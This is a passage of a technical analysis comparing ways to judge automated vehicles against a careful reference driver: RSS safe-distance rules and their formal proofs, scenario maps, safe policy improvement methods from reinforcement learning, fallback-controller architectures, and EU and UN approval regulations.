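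When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make a "proper response" under RSS. It may accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds, and must then brake at b_own or more until the gap is safe again.

In the proof, the front car brakes as hard as expected, and harder than the rear car. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula ensures that some gap remains at the end. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so the guarantee has no time limit.

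Hasuo (2022) stresses in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the logic of RSS, that the proof holds only if b_own, the rear car's braking rate, is smaller than b_ahead, the front car's. Suppose both cars travel at 60 km/h, and the rear car responds after one second and brakes at 9 m/s² while the front car brakes at only 5 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of 4.3 metres, but the gap shrinks by 5.6 metres before the speeds match, so cars that start at the safe distance collide. An ADS with excellent brakes therefore has to use a lower braking rate for itself in the formula than it can achieve.

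The guarantee also depends on how others drive. The car ahead must not reverse or brake harder than b_ahead. Hasuo gives the example of a comet stopping the car ahead instantly, which the proof does not cover. RSS has five principles: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. Each vehicle must follow them and may assume that the others do.

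### The safe distance in the 60 km/h cut-in

In the usual cut-in, the ego vehicle travels at 60 km/h and the other car at 24 km/h. To make RSS comparable with model 1, we can set the response time to 1.15 seconds and assume no acceleration during that time and braking at 7.59 m/s² by both cars. The RSS safe distance is then 19.17 + 18.30 − 2.93 = 34.5 metres, compared with model 1's boundary of 21.0 metres.

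Most of the difference arises because RSS allows for the other car braking to a standstill, which adds 16.4 metres to the 21.0 metres Model 1 needs if that car holds its speed. But the RSS formula also assumes that brakes reach full strength instantly, which reduces the distance by 2.9 metres. An engineer can correct for this by counting half of the 0.6-second build-up in braking as response time, which raises the safe distance to about 39.5 metres.

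RSS has a second safe distance, measured sideways, so that another driver cannot put the ego vehicle in breach just by pulling in less than 34.5 metres ahead. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short, and that the proper response depends on what caused the danger. If the other car pulls in 50 metres ahead and the gap then shrinks to 34.5 metres, the ego vehicle has to brake. If the other car is only 25 metres ahead in its own lane and then moves across, the sideways movement causes the danger, so the other driver must stop moving across and the ego vehicle does not yet have to brake.

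The fifth principle of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues adds a duty to make an evasive manoeuvre if one would avoid a collision with a car that continues as it is, while respecting the ego vehicle's duties to everybody else. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a company web page, gives the example of swerving into the next lane when an object suddenly appears, even if this breaks a rule about lane lines.

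### When keeping the rule implies dominance

Let P be the set of preventable scenarios and E the set of scenarios in which the rule's assumptions hold. The proof shows that an ADS that follows the rule never collides in E. If P lies inside E, following the rule therefore implies pointwise dominance. If some preventable scenarios lie outside E, establishing the implication requires a separate argument that no ADS following the rule can crash in them.

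P lies inside E in the scenario where the car ahead brakes at up to 1 g. With b_ahead set to 1 g and brake build-up included, the safe distance at 60 km/h is about 28 metres. An ADS that always stays at least that far back and responds properly never hits the car ahead. It therefore does at least as well as any reference driver, and showing this doesn't require simulating one.

For cut-ins, P extends well beyond E. In our example, the other car moves sideways for 0.375 seconds before it leaves its wandering zone, so a gap of 34.5 metres at the start of that movement shrinks to 30.8 metres by the end. Model 1 avoids every crash with a steady car at gaps of 21.0 metres or more. Between 21.0 and 30.8 metres, the other driver has cut in too close under RSS, so the distance proof does not apply, but a careful driver would still avoid the crash.

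Whether the duty to evade covers this band depends on the sideways settings. Suppose RSS expects cars to stop their sideways movement by decelerating at 1 m/s² after the same 1.15 seconds. A car crossing at 1 m/s then needs 1.65 metres of sideways room. Cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes are only 1.5 metres apart, so the situation is dangerous as soon as the car starts to move sideways. The other driver has 1.15 seconds to start correcting. After that the ego vehicle has to evade, 0.375 seconds before model 1 would begin to brake. If the other car holds its speed, full braking from the start of the duty avoids a collision at any gap above 14.3 metres, so the duty covers the whole band.

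The rule fails if the other car brakes later. Suppose the gap is 25 metres when that car leaves its wandering zone, and the ADS evades by braking at 3 m/s². This would leave about 0.6 metres between them if the other car kept a steady speed, so the ADS has done what RSS requires. But 2.5 seconds after leaving the zone, the other car brakes to a stop at 7.59 m/s². Even if the ADS switches to full braking instantly, it hits the other car at 16 km/h. Model 1, which has been braking hard for longer, stops 2.2 metres short. Because the ADS has no evasive manoeuvre left when the other car brakes, it has followed the rule, and the driver who cut in is responsible for a crash that model 1 would have prevented.

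Two other kinds of careful driving fall outside the rule. A driver who sees a car in the next lane closing on a parked lorry may slow down before that car starts to pull out, but RSS requires nothing until the sideways distance becomes unsafe. RSS also limits how hard a car may steer to avoid a crash, so a reference driver like NIEON could avoid a crash by swerving harder than RSS allows.

An authority could add these cases to the rule one at a time, for example by requiring the ADS to brake at full strength whenever someone cuts in too close. Each addition would make the rule more like a description of what model 1 does, and would reduce the advantage of not having to model a driver.

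### What has been proved about RSS

The first proofs of RSS were on paper, and they contained mistakes. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected a small error in the original derivation of the distance formula. An engineer at a parts supplier had found the error and posted it on LinkedIn. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) tried to state the RSS rules precisely enough for a computer to check. It compared nine automatic verification tools and found that none could express the problem. For example, none supported delays in the dynamics, and several required a time limit.

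Roohi and colleagues also found that the RSS rules allow for a delayed reaction but assume that each car knows the positions and speeds of the others without delay. They argued informally that cars following the original rules with delayed observations would crash. In our cut-in, a sensor that lags by 0.3 seconds overstates the gap between the cars by three metres.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, supplied the missing proofs using KeYmaera X, a prover that a person guides. They modelled RSS in differential dynamic logic and proved that two cars in the same lane never collide if they follow RSS, whether they are travelling in the same direction or towards each other. For cars travelling in the same direction, the invariant is that the rear car, if it braked now, would stop behind the point where the front car would stop.

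Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the safe distance is the smallest possible. At any shorter distance, some behaviour that the assumptions permit would lead to a collision. The extra metres in the cut-in therefore result from the assumptions, and no formula could remove them without changing what the other car may do. They left sideways movement for future work, because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping first. Their proof therefore does not cover the part of RSS that assigns responsibility for a cut-in.

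Strauss and Mitsch derived a runtime monitor from the same model. The monitor is a formula that a computer evaluates on measured positions, speeds and accelerations while the car drives. In one simulated test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, early enough that a proper response could have prevented the collision that followed.

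Later proofs cover more situations:

- Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, proved that a vehicle with an unknown controller stays safe if it switches to the RSS response in time. In their example, a car pulls over to the roadside. The proof guarantees that it reaches its stopping place only if the other vehicles hold their speed, and otherwise guarantees only that it does not collide.
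- *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the approach to junctions by splitting a complicated scenario into simpler ones and proving a rule for each.
- *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) models a safety architecture based on RSS in Event-B, another formal method.
- Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a similar rule for one motorway lane, for trips of any length and with reaction times and braking that vary within limits.
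- *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) combines a KeYmaera X model with a runtime monitor for the part of Autoware that follows waypoints. It doesn't concern RSS.

Prebet and colleagues also used their rule to check two neural networks that had learned to drive in a simulator, and found many situations in which the networks chose an unsafe action. They attribute part of the problem to differences between the simulator and the written specification. Because the rule concerns only the ego vehicle's action in each situation, they could search every situation in their model for violations without simulating a second driver.

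Eberhart and colleagues point out that each new scenario needs its own rule and proof. None of these proofs involves a reference driver, so an authority that wants pointwise dominance still has to show that the preventable scenarios satisfy the proofs' assumptions.

### Maps of preventable scenarios

The other substitute is a map of the reference driver's critical gaps, like the charts in Annex 3 of Regulation 157. Unlike RSS, the map needs no safety margin, because it matches the reference driver's result exactly at every point it covers.

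Small maps take little computing time. With 20 values each for the ego vehicle's speed, the other car's speed and its sideways speed, a map has 8,000 entries. Finding each critical gap to within 0.1 metres by repeated halving takes ten simulations. At a hundredth of a second per simulation, the whole map takes about 13 minutes.

Each added quantity multiplies the size of the map. If the map must also cover the other car's braking, the grip of the road, the ego vehicle's position in its lane, and the distance and speed of a car behind, it has eight quantities in total. With 20 values each, they give 25.6 billion entries. The simulations would take 81 years on one machine, or a month on a thousand. Even then, the map covers only cars whose movement a few numbers can describe, which excludes a car that swerves, hesitates and swerves again.

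Storing a single critical gap per entry can also give wrong verdicts. In our cut-in, with the other car moving across at 0.7 m/s, the driver in the Fuzzy Safety Model avoids a crash in two separate ranges of gap, measured when the sideways movement starts. Below about 10.4 metres, the driver keeps going and passes before the other car arrives. Above 18.1 metres, the driver brakes in time. Between these gaps, the driver brakes but still crashes. A search by halving would find only one of the two edges.

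For judging a single crash, a map has little advantage over running the reference driver on the recording, which takes a hundredth of a second and works however the other car moves. Maps are more useful for drafting rules, because people can see where the boundary lies.

Neither method works as a warning during the drive. When a car starts to cut in, the ADS cannot determine whether that car will hold its speed or brake, and therefore which entry of the map applies. An RSS check needs only the present positions and speeds because the formula allows for the worst permitted behaviour.

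### What the caution costs

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a rule that permits agile driving, because a very defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. A car would be that defensive if b_ahead were unlimited, for example, because it would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to choose the settings, since these define what each driver may assume about the others. The table shows the effect of the settings at 60 km/h. The second row uses sample values that Hasuo quotes. The last column assumes a lane full of five-metre cars spaced exactly at the safe distance.

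| Response time | Acceleration while responding | Own braking | Braking of the car ahead | Safe distance in the cut-in | Safe distance behind a car at 60 km/h | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 s | 0 | 7.6 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² | 34.5 m | 19.2 m | 2,480 |
| 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39.6 m | 25.0 m | 2,000 |
| 1.15 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 62.7 m | 48.1 m | 1,130 |
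| 1.15 s | 0 | 7.6 m/s² | Unlimited | 37.5 m | 37.5 m | 1,410 |

Regulation 157's own minimum following distance of 26.7 metres would allow about 1,890 cars. An ADS that responds in 0.3 seconds can therefore keep to RSS with gentle braking and not reduce traffic flow, while one that responds as slowly as model 1 and brakes as gently would cut the flow by 40 per cent. *Vision Zero* (2019), a paper in which Mobileye extends RSS to human drivers, argues that its method can eliminate accidents without reducing traffic flow, but its formal guarantee holds only when everyone on the road complies with RSS.

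Caution also causes unnecessary braking. In the Joint Research Centre's motorway test, the RSS driver sometimes braked hard for cars that stayed in their own lane. Hasuo notes that proper responses can be uncomfortable and use more fuel. Ruan and colleagues replaced the RSS distances with less cautious ones for their search because they needed to know which crashes were physically avoidable, but they consider the caution desirable in a deployed vehicle.

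In return, the authority gets a check that works on every second of every drive, including the near misses that a collision count ignores. The rule takes little computation, because the ADS can work out a limit for each surrounding car separately and obey the strictest. Its settings are also easier to choose than a careful driver's reaction time, because engineers can measure the response time and braking of the ADS on a test track. The main thing left to argue about is the behaviour of other road users.

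These advantages are greatest in ordinary following, where the rule makes the reference driver unnecessary. In the cut-in with a steady car, an authority could use both the rule and the reference driver. If a crash began with a gap above 30.8 metres, the ADS broke the RSS rule, and the authority can show this without a simulation. For a gap between 21.0 and 30.8 metres, the authority has to run the reference driver or check whether the ADS evaded as required. Below 21.0 metres, model 1 would have crashed too, so the ADS could be faulted only for failing to evade as required.

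## What do guarantees of doing no worse than a baseline achieve?

In control engineering, and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, engineers often have a controller that works and a new one that may work better. Both fields offer guarantees that switching to the new one won't make anything worse. If we treat the reference driver as the old controller, these guarantees sound much like what Regulation 157 requires.

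A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the cut-in, the state could be the gap and the two speeds, and the actions could be different strengths of braking. Each action earns a reward. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy's performance is its expected return. The baseline policy is the existing controller, and the new policy must perform at least as well as it does.

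Suppose a run earns 1 if it ends without a collision and 0 otherwise, so a policy's performance is its probability of avoiding a crash. In the table of 10,000 cut-ins, the reference driver crashed 90 times and the ADS 70 times, so their performances are 0.991 and 0.993. Requiring the ADS to do no worse than the baseline is then the same as the average rule.

### Judging a new policy from old drives

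Running an untested policy can be dangerous, so researchers estimate its performance from recordings of other policies. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a method for calculating a lower bound on a policy's expected return from such recordings. The companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), uses that bound to decide whether to accept a new policy.

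The method multiplies the return of each recorded run by a weight, much as importance sampling does for scenarios:

w = product over all steps of π_new(action | state) / π_old(action | state).

If the recorded driver braked hard at a certain gap 10 per cent of the time and the new policy would do so 90 per cent of the time, a run with hard braking is weighted by nine and a run without it by one-ninth. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance. But if a run contains ten such decisions, its weight can reach 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

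The test uses a fifth of the recordings to choose one candidate policy. From the rest, it calculates a lower bound on the candidate's performance that holds with probability 1 − δ, and it accepts the candidate only if the bound reaches the baseline's performance. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". Thomas and colleagues keep the two sets apart because each policy tested on the same data could pass by luck. With two policies the error rate can reach 2δ, and a search tries far more than two.

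The strictness of the test depends on how the lower bound is calculated. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applies Hoeffding's inequality, which was used earlier to find the number of samples for a mean, to estimates of this kind. If the ADS did all the recorded driving itself, every weight is 1. With 10,000 runs and a δ of 5 per cent, the inequality then gives a margin of 0.0136 and a lower bound of 0.979, so the ADS fails against a baseline of 0.991. It would need about 461,000 runs to pass with this bound. The usual normal approximation gives a lower bound of 0.9916 from the same 10,000 runs, and the ADS passes.

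Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "semi-safe". In their trials on skewed data with a permitted error rate of 5 per cent, a strict bound never erred in 100,000 attempts, while a method based on resampling the data erred about 5 per cent of the time. The resampling method is more useful to an authority that accepts a small risk of the real error rate being above the stated one.

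Recordings of the regulation's own reference drivers would be useless for this test. Model 1 always does the same thing in the same situation, so the weight of a run is zero unless the ADS would have done exactly the same. An ADS that brakes a little earlier would get an estimated performance of zero and fail. The recorded drivers have to vary in how they respond to the same situation, as people do. Traffic also has to stay the same after the recordings are made, and Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate otherwise.

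The risk of accepting a bad policy can accumulate over software updates. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's bound on this risk over k rounds of improvement from 2δ to kδ. With δ at 5 per cent, the bound for ten updates is 50 per cent, so an authority that wants an overall bound of 5 per cent has to set δ at 0.5 per cent for each update.

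*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses a similar test for policies that may abstain, in which case the baseline decides. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method adopted a policy worse than the baseline at most 5 per cent of the time.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, build the caution into the policy. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each state in the recordings. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated return among those with counts of at least N. The table shows their worked example, with its four actions labelled as strengths of braking.

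| Action | Estimated return | Baseline's probability | Enough data? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.1 |
| Gentle | 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 |
| Firm | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.7 |
| Full | 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 |

Full braking looks best, but the estimate is based on too few cases, so the new policy brakes fully no more often than the baseline did.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's performance is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

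ζ = (4 V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) ln(2 S A 2^S / δ) ) − estimated gain.

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and V_max the largest possible return. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step into the future. The estimated gain is how much the new policy outperforms the baseline in a model of the world built from the recordings.

The main step of the proof shows that this model estimates performance nearly correctly for any policy that copies the baseline where data are scarce. Errors in the rarely seen actions don't matter because the baseline made the recordings, so the proof can treat each stretch of copied behaviour as a single long action whose results were recorded directly. For any such policy, the estimated and true performance differ by at most half of the first term in ζ. The new policy and the baseline are both such policies,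 so their errors add up to at most the whole term. The new policy also performs best of these policies in the model, so its estimated gain is never negative.

This takes a lot of data. For 100 states, four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, a δ of 10 per cent and a permitted loss of 0.1, the formula requires about 100 million samples of each action in each state. Most of that comes from the term 2^S, which allows for actions that could lead to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) shrinks this term by treating each action with many outcomes as a chain of two-way outcomes, but still needs more than 10 million samples.

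In the cut-in, ten gaps and ten closing speeds make 100 states. Taking 10 million samples of each of four braking strengths in every state requires 4 billion decisions, or nearly 13 years of non-stop cut-ins at ten decisions a second. A permitted loss of 0.1 would still allow roughly ten extra crashes per 100 cut-ins, and reducing that to one per 1,000 would require 10,000 times as much data. Discounting also lets a policy gain merely by delaying a crash, because at γ = 0.95 and the same decision rate, a crash after two seconds counts only 36 per cent as much as an immediate one. Raising γ to 0.99 largely fixes this but requires 25 times as much data.

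In practice, researchers choose a small N and test it by experiment. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 20 in a maze of 25 squares. With a δ of 5 per cent, the formula then gives a maximum loss of about 128, which is no constraint because returns in that maze lie between 0 and 1. Over 100,000 repetitions, however, SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in its worst 1 per cent of runs, with slight exceptions on the smallest datasets, whereas ordinary learning from the same data sometimes produced catastrophic policies.

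Driving has continuous states, so no two gaps are exactly the same. Laroche and colleagues counted similar states together in a simulated helicopter task, based on the distance between them. That could mislead in a cut-in, because model 1 crashes at a gap of 20.9 metres and stops at 21.1. SPIBB also needs the baseline's probabilities as an input. Annex 3 supplies them for its two models, but nobody has them for a "competent and careful human driver". *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for a baseline estimated from recordings.

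Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool the samples of actions known to share the same unknown probabilities. In driving, these shared probabilities could depend on the grip of the road. Pooling made SPIBB more than 100 times as data-efficient in some tests. Some runs still fell below the baseline, and they fell further with pooling, because one wrong estimate affects many states. These losses were all within ζ, the loss the guarantee allows, but ζ was about 2,895 in one test.

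Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that SPIBB guarantees only approximate improvement on a baseline that engineers have to assume is safe. They add a shield, a list of permitted actions for each state. They use the recordings to calculate a range for the probability of each outcome, assume the worst values in those ranges, and forbid any action that leaves too low a chance of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state. In a maze with moving ghosts, the average of the worst ten of 1,000 runs with the shield was better than the average of all runs without it, for every dataset size.

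The shield sets an absolute limit on risk, which was 1 per cent in the maze and 20 per cent in the other three tests. The limit applies afresh from each state, so risks already taken don't count towards it. Galesloot and colleagues assume that every state has a permitted action, and fall back on the least bad actions where there is none. A car that cuts in two metres ahead creates a state with no permitted action.

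### Learning while in use

Some methods learn while the system is operating. The simplest setting is a bandit, in which a program repeatedly chooses between actions whose rewards arrive at once and don't affect later choices. A conservative bandit algorithm may experiment, but at every moment it must, with high probability, keep its total reward to at least a fixed share of what the baseline would have earned. Conservative exploration applies the same idea where actions also change the state. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) studies bandits in which the program sees some information about the situation before each choice, and uses confidence bounds to estimate how good a policy is before executing it.

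Requiring the ADS to achieve a high share of the reference driver's score can still be lax when crashes are rare. Suppose the reference driver avoids a crash in 9,910 of 10,000 cut-ins. If the required share is 99 per cent, the ADS needs to avoid a crash in only 9,811, so it may have 189 crashes, compared with the reference driver's 90. A share of 99.99 per cent allows no extra crashes, which leaves almost no room for experiments.

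In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove that a policy improves steadily if each update stays close to the current policy. Their algorithm matched or exceeded strong competitors on a standard set of 57 Atari games. The baseline here is the current policy, so an authority would still need to compare the program with the reference driver separately.

### Why a better average allows counterexamples

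Even with unlimited data, these guarantees cover only expected return. An ADS that has 70 crashes when the reference driver has 90 satisfies all of them, although ten of its crashes are ones the reference driver avoids. Thomas and colleagues' test checks one average, and SPIBB doesn't check individual runs.

Reinforcement learning can get closer to pointwise dominance. In a fully known model, the standard step for improving a policy never lowers the expected return from any state, so the new policy does at least as well on average from every starting gap and speed. But that average is taken over the other car's possible next moves. Suppose that from one state the baseline crashes if the other car turns back, which happens 2 per cent of the time, and the new policy crashes if that car brakes to a stop, which happens 1 per cent of the time. The new policy is better on average from that state,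 but it isn't pointwise dominant, because the baseline would have avoided the crashes with braking cars.

The guarantee becomes pointwise only if the state also includes everything the other car will do. That is possible in a simulator with fixed scenarios, but each scenario then needs its own data, and engineers could instead run both drivers through the scenario and compare them.

### Handing over to a trusted controller

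Control engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to upgrade the control software of a running system safely. An advanced controller, which may be a black box such as a neural network, is normally in control. A simpler baseline controller has a safety proof. A decision module monitors the state and switches to the baseline controller before the system leaves the region where that proof applies. Once the danger has passed, the module can switch back.

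The safety proof for the whole system needs no knowledge of the advanced controller's internal workings. Eberhart and colleagues, who proved such architectures safe for automated driving, use a logic whose statements have five parts:

A : [P] α [Q] : G.

If the program α starts in a state where P is true, and the surroundings satisfy A throughout, then G is true throughout and Q is true at the end. The rule for switching programs requires that whenever the module interrupts the first program, the state at that instant satisfies the second program's P. If the fallback is the RSS response, P requires a gap of at least the RSS safe distance, so the module has to switch while the gap is still that long.

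If control can switch back, the two controllers could take turns for ever and the vehicle might never finish its manoeuvre. Eberhart and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of switches or using timers. They tested the architecture in simulation with a research planner from Mazda, which had to move the vehicle to the hard shoulder and stop it at a chosen place. In one run, another car braked for half a second while the vehicle was speeding up to merge. The collision-avoiding controller took over and then gave control back, and the vehicle still reached the chosen place. None of the simulations ended in a collision.

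### What the reference driver can still achieve

A vehicle that uses the reference driver as its baseline controller may still do worse than the reference driver. If the ADS drives normally and model 1 takes over in an emergency, model 1 starts from the state that the ADS has reached, which may be worse than the state model 1 would have been in if it had been driving all along.

Take the usual cut-in with a gap of 22 metres, where model 1 avoids a crash with a metre to spare. Suppose the ADS wrongly predicts that the other car will turn back, and speeds up at 1 m/s². After 1.15 seconds, exactly when model 1 would have started to brake, the decision module hands over to model 1. The ego vehicle is now 1.15 m/s faster and 0.66 metres closer to the other car than if model 1 had driven throughout. Model 1 needs 11.4 metres to avoid a crash but has only 9.8, so the ego vehicle hits the other car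 at about 18 km/h. This crash is a counterexample, even though the reference driver did all the braking.

SPIBB has the same weakness within a single run. The new policy may choose a well-documented action that leads to a rarely seen state and then copy the baseline there, though the baseline might never have entered that state. Laroche and colleagues' theorem accounts for this only on average.

### When switching does give pointwise dominance

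Handing over at the right time can remove the problem. Suppose the decision module could always predict correctly whether model 1, if it took over now, would avoid a collision for the rest of the scenario. In a preventable scenario, model 1 would do so if it took over at the start. If the module hands over at the last moment when this is still true, model 1 avoids the crash, so the combined system has no counterexamples. In the 22-metre cut-in, that moment comes about 0.4 seconds after the other car leaves its wandering zone.

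This works in a simulator, but on the road the module would have to know what the other car will do next. It can instead allow for the worst case. At 60 km/h, model 1 can cope even with a car that immediately brakes to a stop, provided the gap is at least about 39.5 metres. In any closer cut-in, that is not guaranteed, so the module has to hand over to model 1 at once, before the vehicle's drive diverges from model 1's. The vehicle then does exactly what model 1 would have done, and again there are no counterexamples.

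The vehicle loses the benefit of a better ADS in the cut-ins where it matters most. An ADS that brakes after 0.5 seconds and reaches 9 m/s² in another 0.2 seconds needs a gap of 11.5 metres. At a gap of 15 metres it would avoid the crash, but the module has handed over to model 1, which needs 21 metres. The crash doesn't break pointwise dominance, because it counts as unpreventable, but it probably breaks the regulation, since paragraph 5.1.1 requires the system to avoid any collision that it safely can.

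A speed limit based on the reference driver avoids both problems, and it needs only information about the past. From the start of the conflict, the vehicle's computer runs a live simulation of model 1, using the measured movements of the other car. The ADS may drive as it likes as long as it is never faster than the simulated driver. Its gap is then never smaller than the simulated driver's, by the earlier proof that compared speeds. The ADS can still brake earlier and harder, so it still avoids the crash at 15 metres. In the 22-metre cut-in, the limit stops it from speeding up.

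The conditions of that proof still apply, and the real brakes have to be at least as good as the simulated ones.

Such a limit requires the ADS to slow down whenever the reference driver does, which Regulation 157 does not. This has little downside with model 1, which hardly ever braked needlessly in the Joint Research Centre's motorway test. The Fuzzy Safety Model did so thousands of times, and an ADS under its limit would have to slow down each time too.

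The simulation also has to restart with each conflict, because over a long drive the simulated car would end up in different traffic from the real one. Each time, the simulated driver starts at the ego vehicle's current speed, so the limit cannot correct an ADS that approaches a school too fast.

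## What must a manufacturer show to have a vehicle approved?

A manufacturer that builds a simulated careful driver into its cars must still convince an approval authority that the cars are safe enough to sell. Under Regulation 157, part of this is a calculation, because anyone can run the two driver models in Annex 3 to find which crashes are preventable. Newer rules cover far more kinds of vehicles and roads, and leave the manufacturer to choose and defend more of the standard.

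### The EU's rule for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that need no driver, such as shuttles within a fixed area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. It has a formula for cut-ins but no reference driver. The ADS must avoid the crash if the time to collision exceeds a limit at the moment when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into the lane. The limits in the regulation's table match

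v_rel / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v_rel is the closing speed, β the ego vehicle's hardest braking, ρ the time it needs to start braking and τ the time the braking takes to build up. For most vehicles these are 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. The values describe a machine, since the driver in model 1 needs 1.15 seconds to start braking.

In the usual cut-in, with a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.08 seconds, or 10.8 metres. This corresponds to a gap of 17.6 metres when the other car leaves its wandering zone. Regulation 157's formula gives 18.6 metres and model 1 gives 21.0. An ADS that copied model 1 would therefore break the EU rule at every gap between 17.6 and 21.0 metres.

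If passengers are standing, the braking rate β drops to 2.4 m/s² and the limit rises to 22.4 metres, so the shuttle is not required to avoid some collisions with cars that it would have to avoid if its passengers were seated. For conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, β stays at 6 m/s² even if passengers are standing. The choice of braking rate therefore determines how much risk passengers must bear to protect people outside the vehicle.

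A fixed requirement can also give a different result from a comparison with a human. If something hides a crossing pedestrian from the ADS, the EU rule requires the vehicle to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. In the Santa Monica crash, where an SUV hid the child, the Waymo car slowed by roughly 18 km/h, while Waymo's modelled human would have slowed by only about 5. The car did much better than the modelled human, but it would have narrowly failed the EU rule unless its speed at contact, reported only as under 6 mph, was below about 4.6 mph.

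An authority can check these limits on a recording without simulating a second driver. However, a manufacturer may use its own parameters instead of the regulation's if it documents them, shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, and supports its assumptions with data from vehicles in service. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the Joint Research Centre's guide to the regulation, contains no guidance on these formulas, so authorities have little help in judging a manufacturer's alternatives.

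For cars that park themselves, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaced the cut-in and pedestrian limits with a duty to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in the vehicle's path. No vehicle can meet this duty if it is read literally. At 10 km/h, a car with the braking values above needs 1.3 metres to stop, so it will hit a child who steps out one metre ahead. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests, so it has to decide which collisions to excuse.

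### A target for the remaining risk

The EU's formulas cover only a few kinds of conflict. For the risk that remains, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, data on competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the technology. A footnote suggests a criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation.

By the 3/n rule, it takes 30 million hours of driving without a death to show at 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle meets this target. Until 2026, EU rules let a manufacturer register only 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year, and the amendment lifted that cap only for self-parking cars. A fleet of 1,500 driving ten hours a day would need five and a half years to reach 30 million hours, so nobody can supply that evidence before approval.

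Ciuffo and colleagues therefore describe three ways to estimate the risk:

- Engineers simulate a sample of scenarios, including the effects of sensor errors, and weight each scenario by how often it occurs.
- They rerun the current software on recordings of whole trips and count the crashes it would have had.
- They split a failure into independent parts and measure each part on the road. If a crash happens only when the camera and the radar both miss a merging car, and each misses one car in 10,000, both miss one in 100 million. About 30,000 clean encounters per sensor would support this figure, instead of 300 million for the pair.

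The last method fails if the parts are not independent, for example because heavy spray blinds both sensors at once.

The target is an average. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. An ADS can meet this target and still have crashes that a careful driver would have avoided, and the drivers it is compared with include careless ones. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that accident data do not separate out competent and careful drivers, and that data on fatal accidents are especially skewed. They suggest that a manufacturer could compensate with a more ambitious target, and they accept expert judgement where suitable data are missing.

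### The UN's 2026 rules

In June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations, adopted two rules for automated driving in general. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 provides a basis for national rules in countries such as the United States and China, which do not use the UN's system of mutual approvals. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to that system, so an approval in one country counts in the others that apply the regulation.

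No authority can yet approve a vehicle under Regulation 185. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the parties that they have six months, until the end of January 2027, to object to the regulation. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, it will then be adopted and take effect the same day. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

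The regulation requires the ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but only "as a general concept". It contains nothing like the charts in Annex 3. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that both rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

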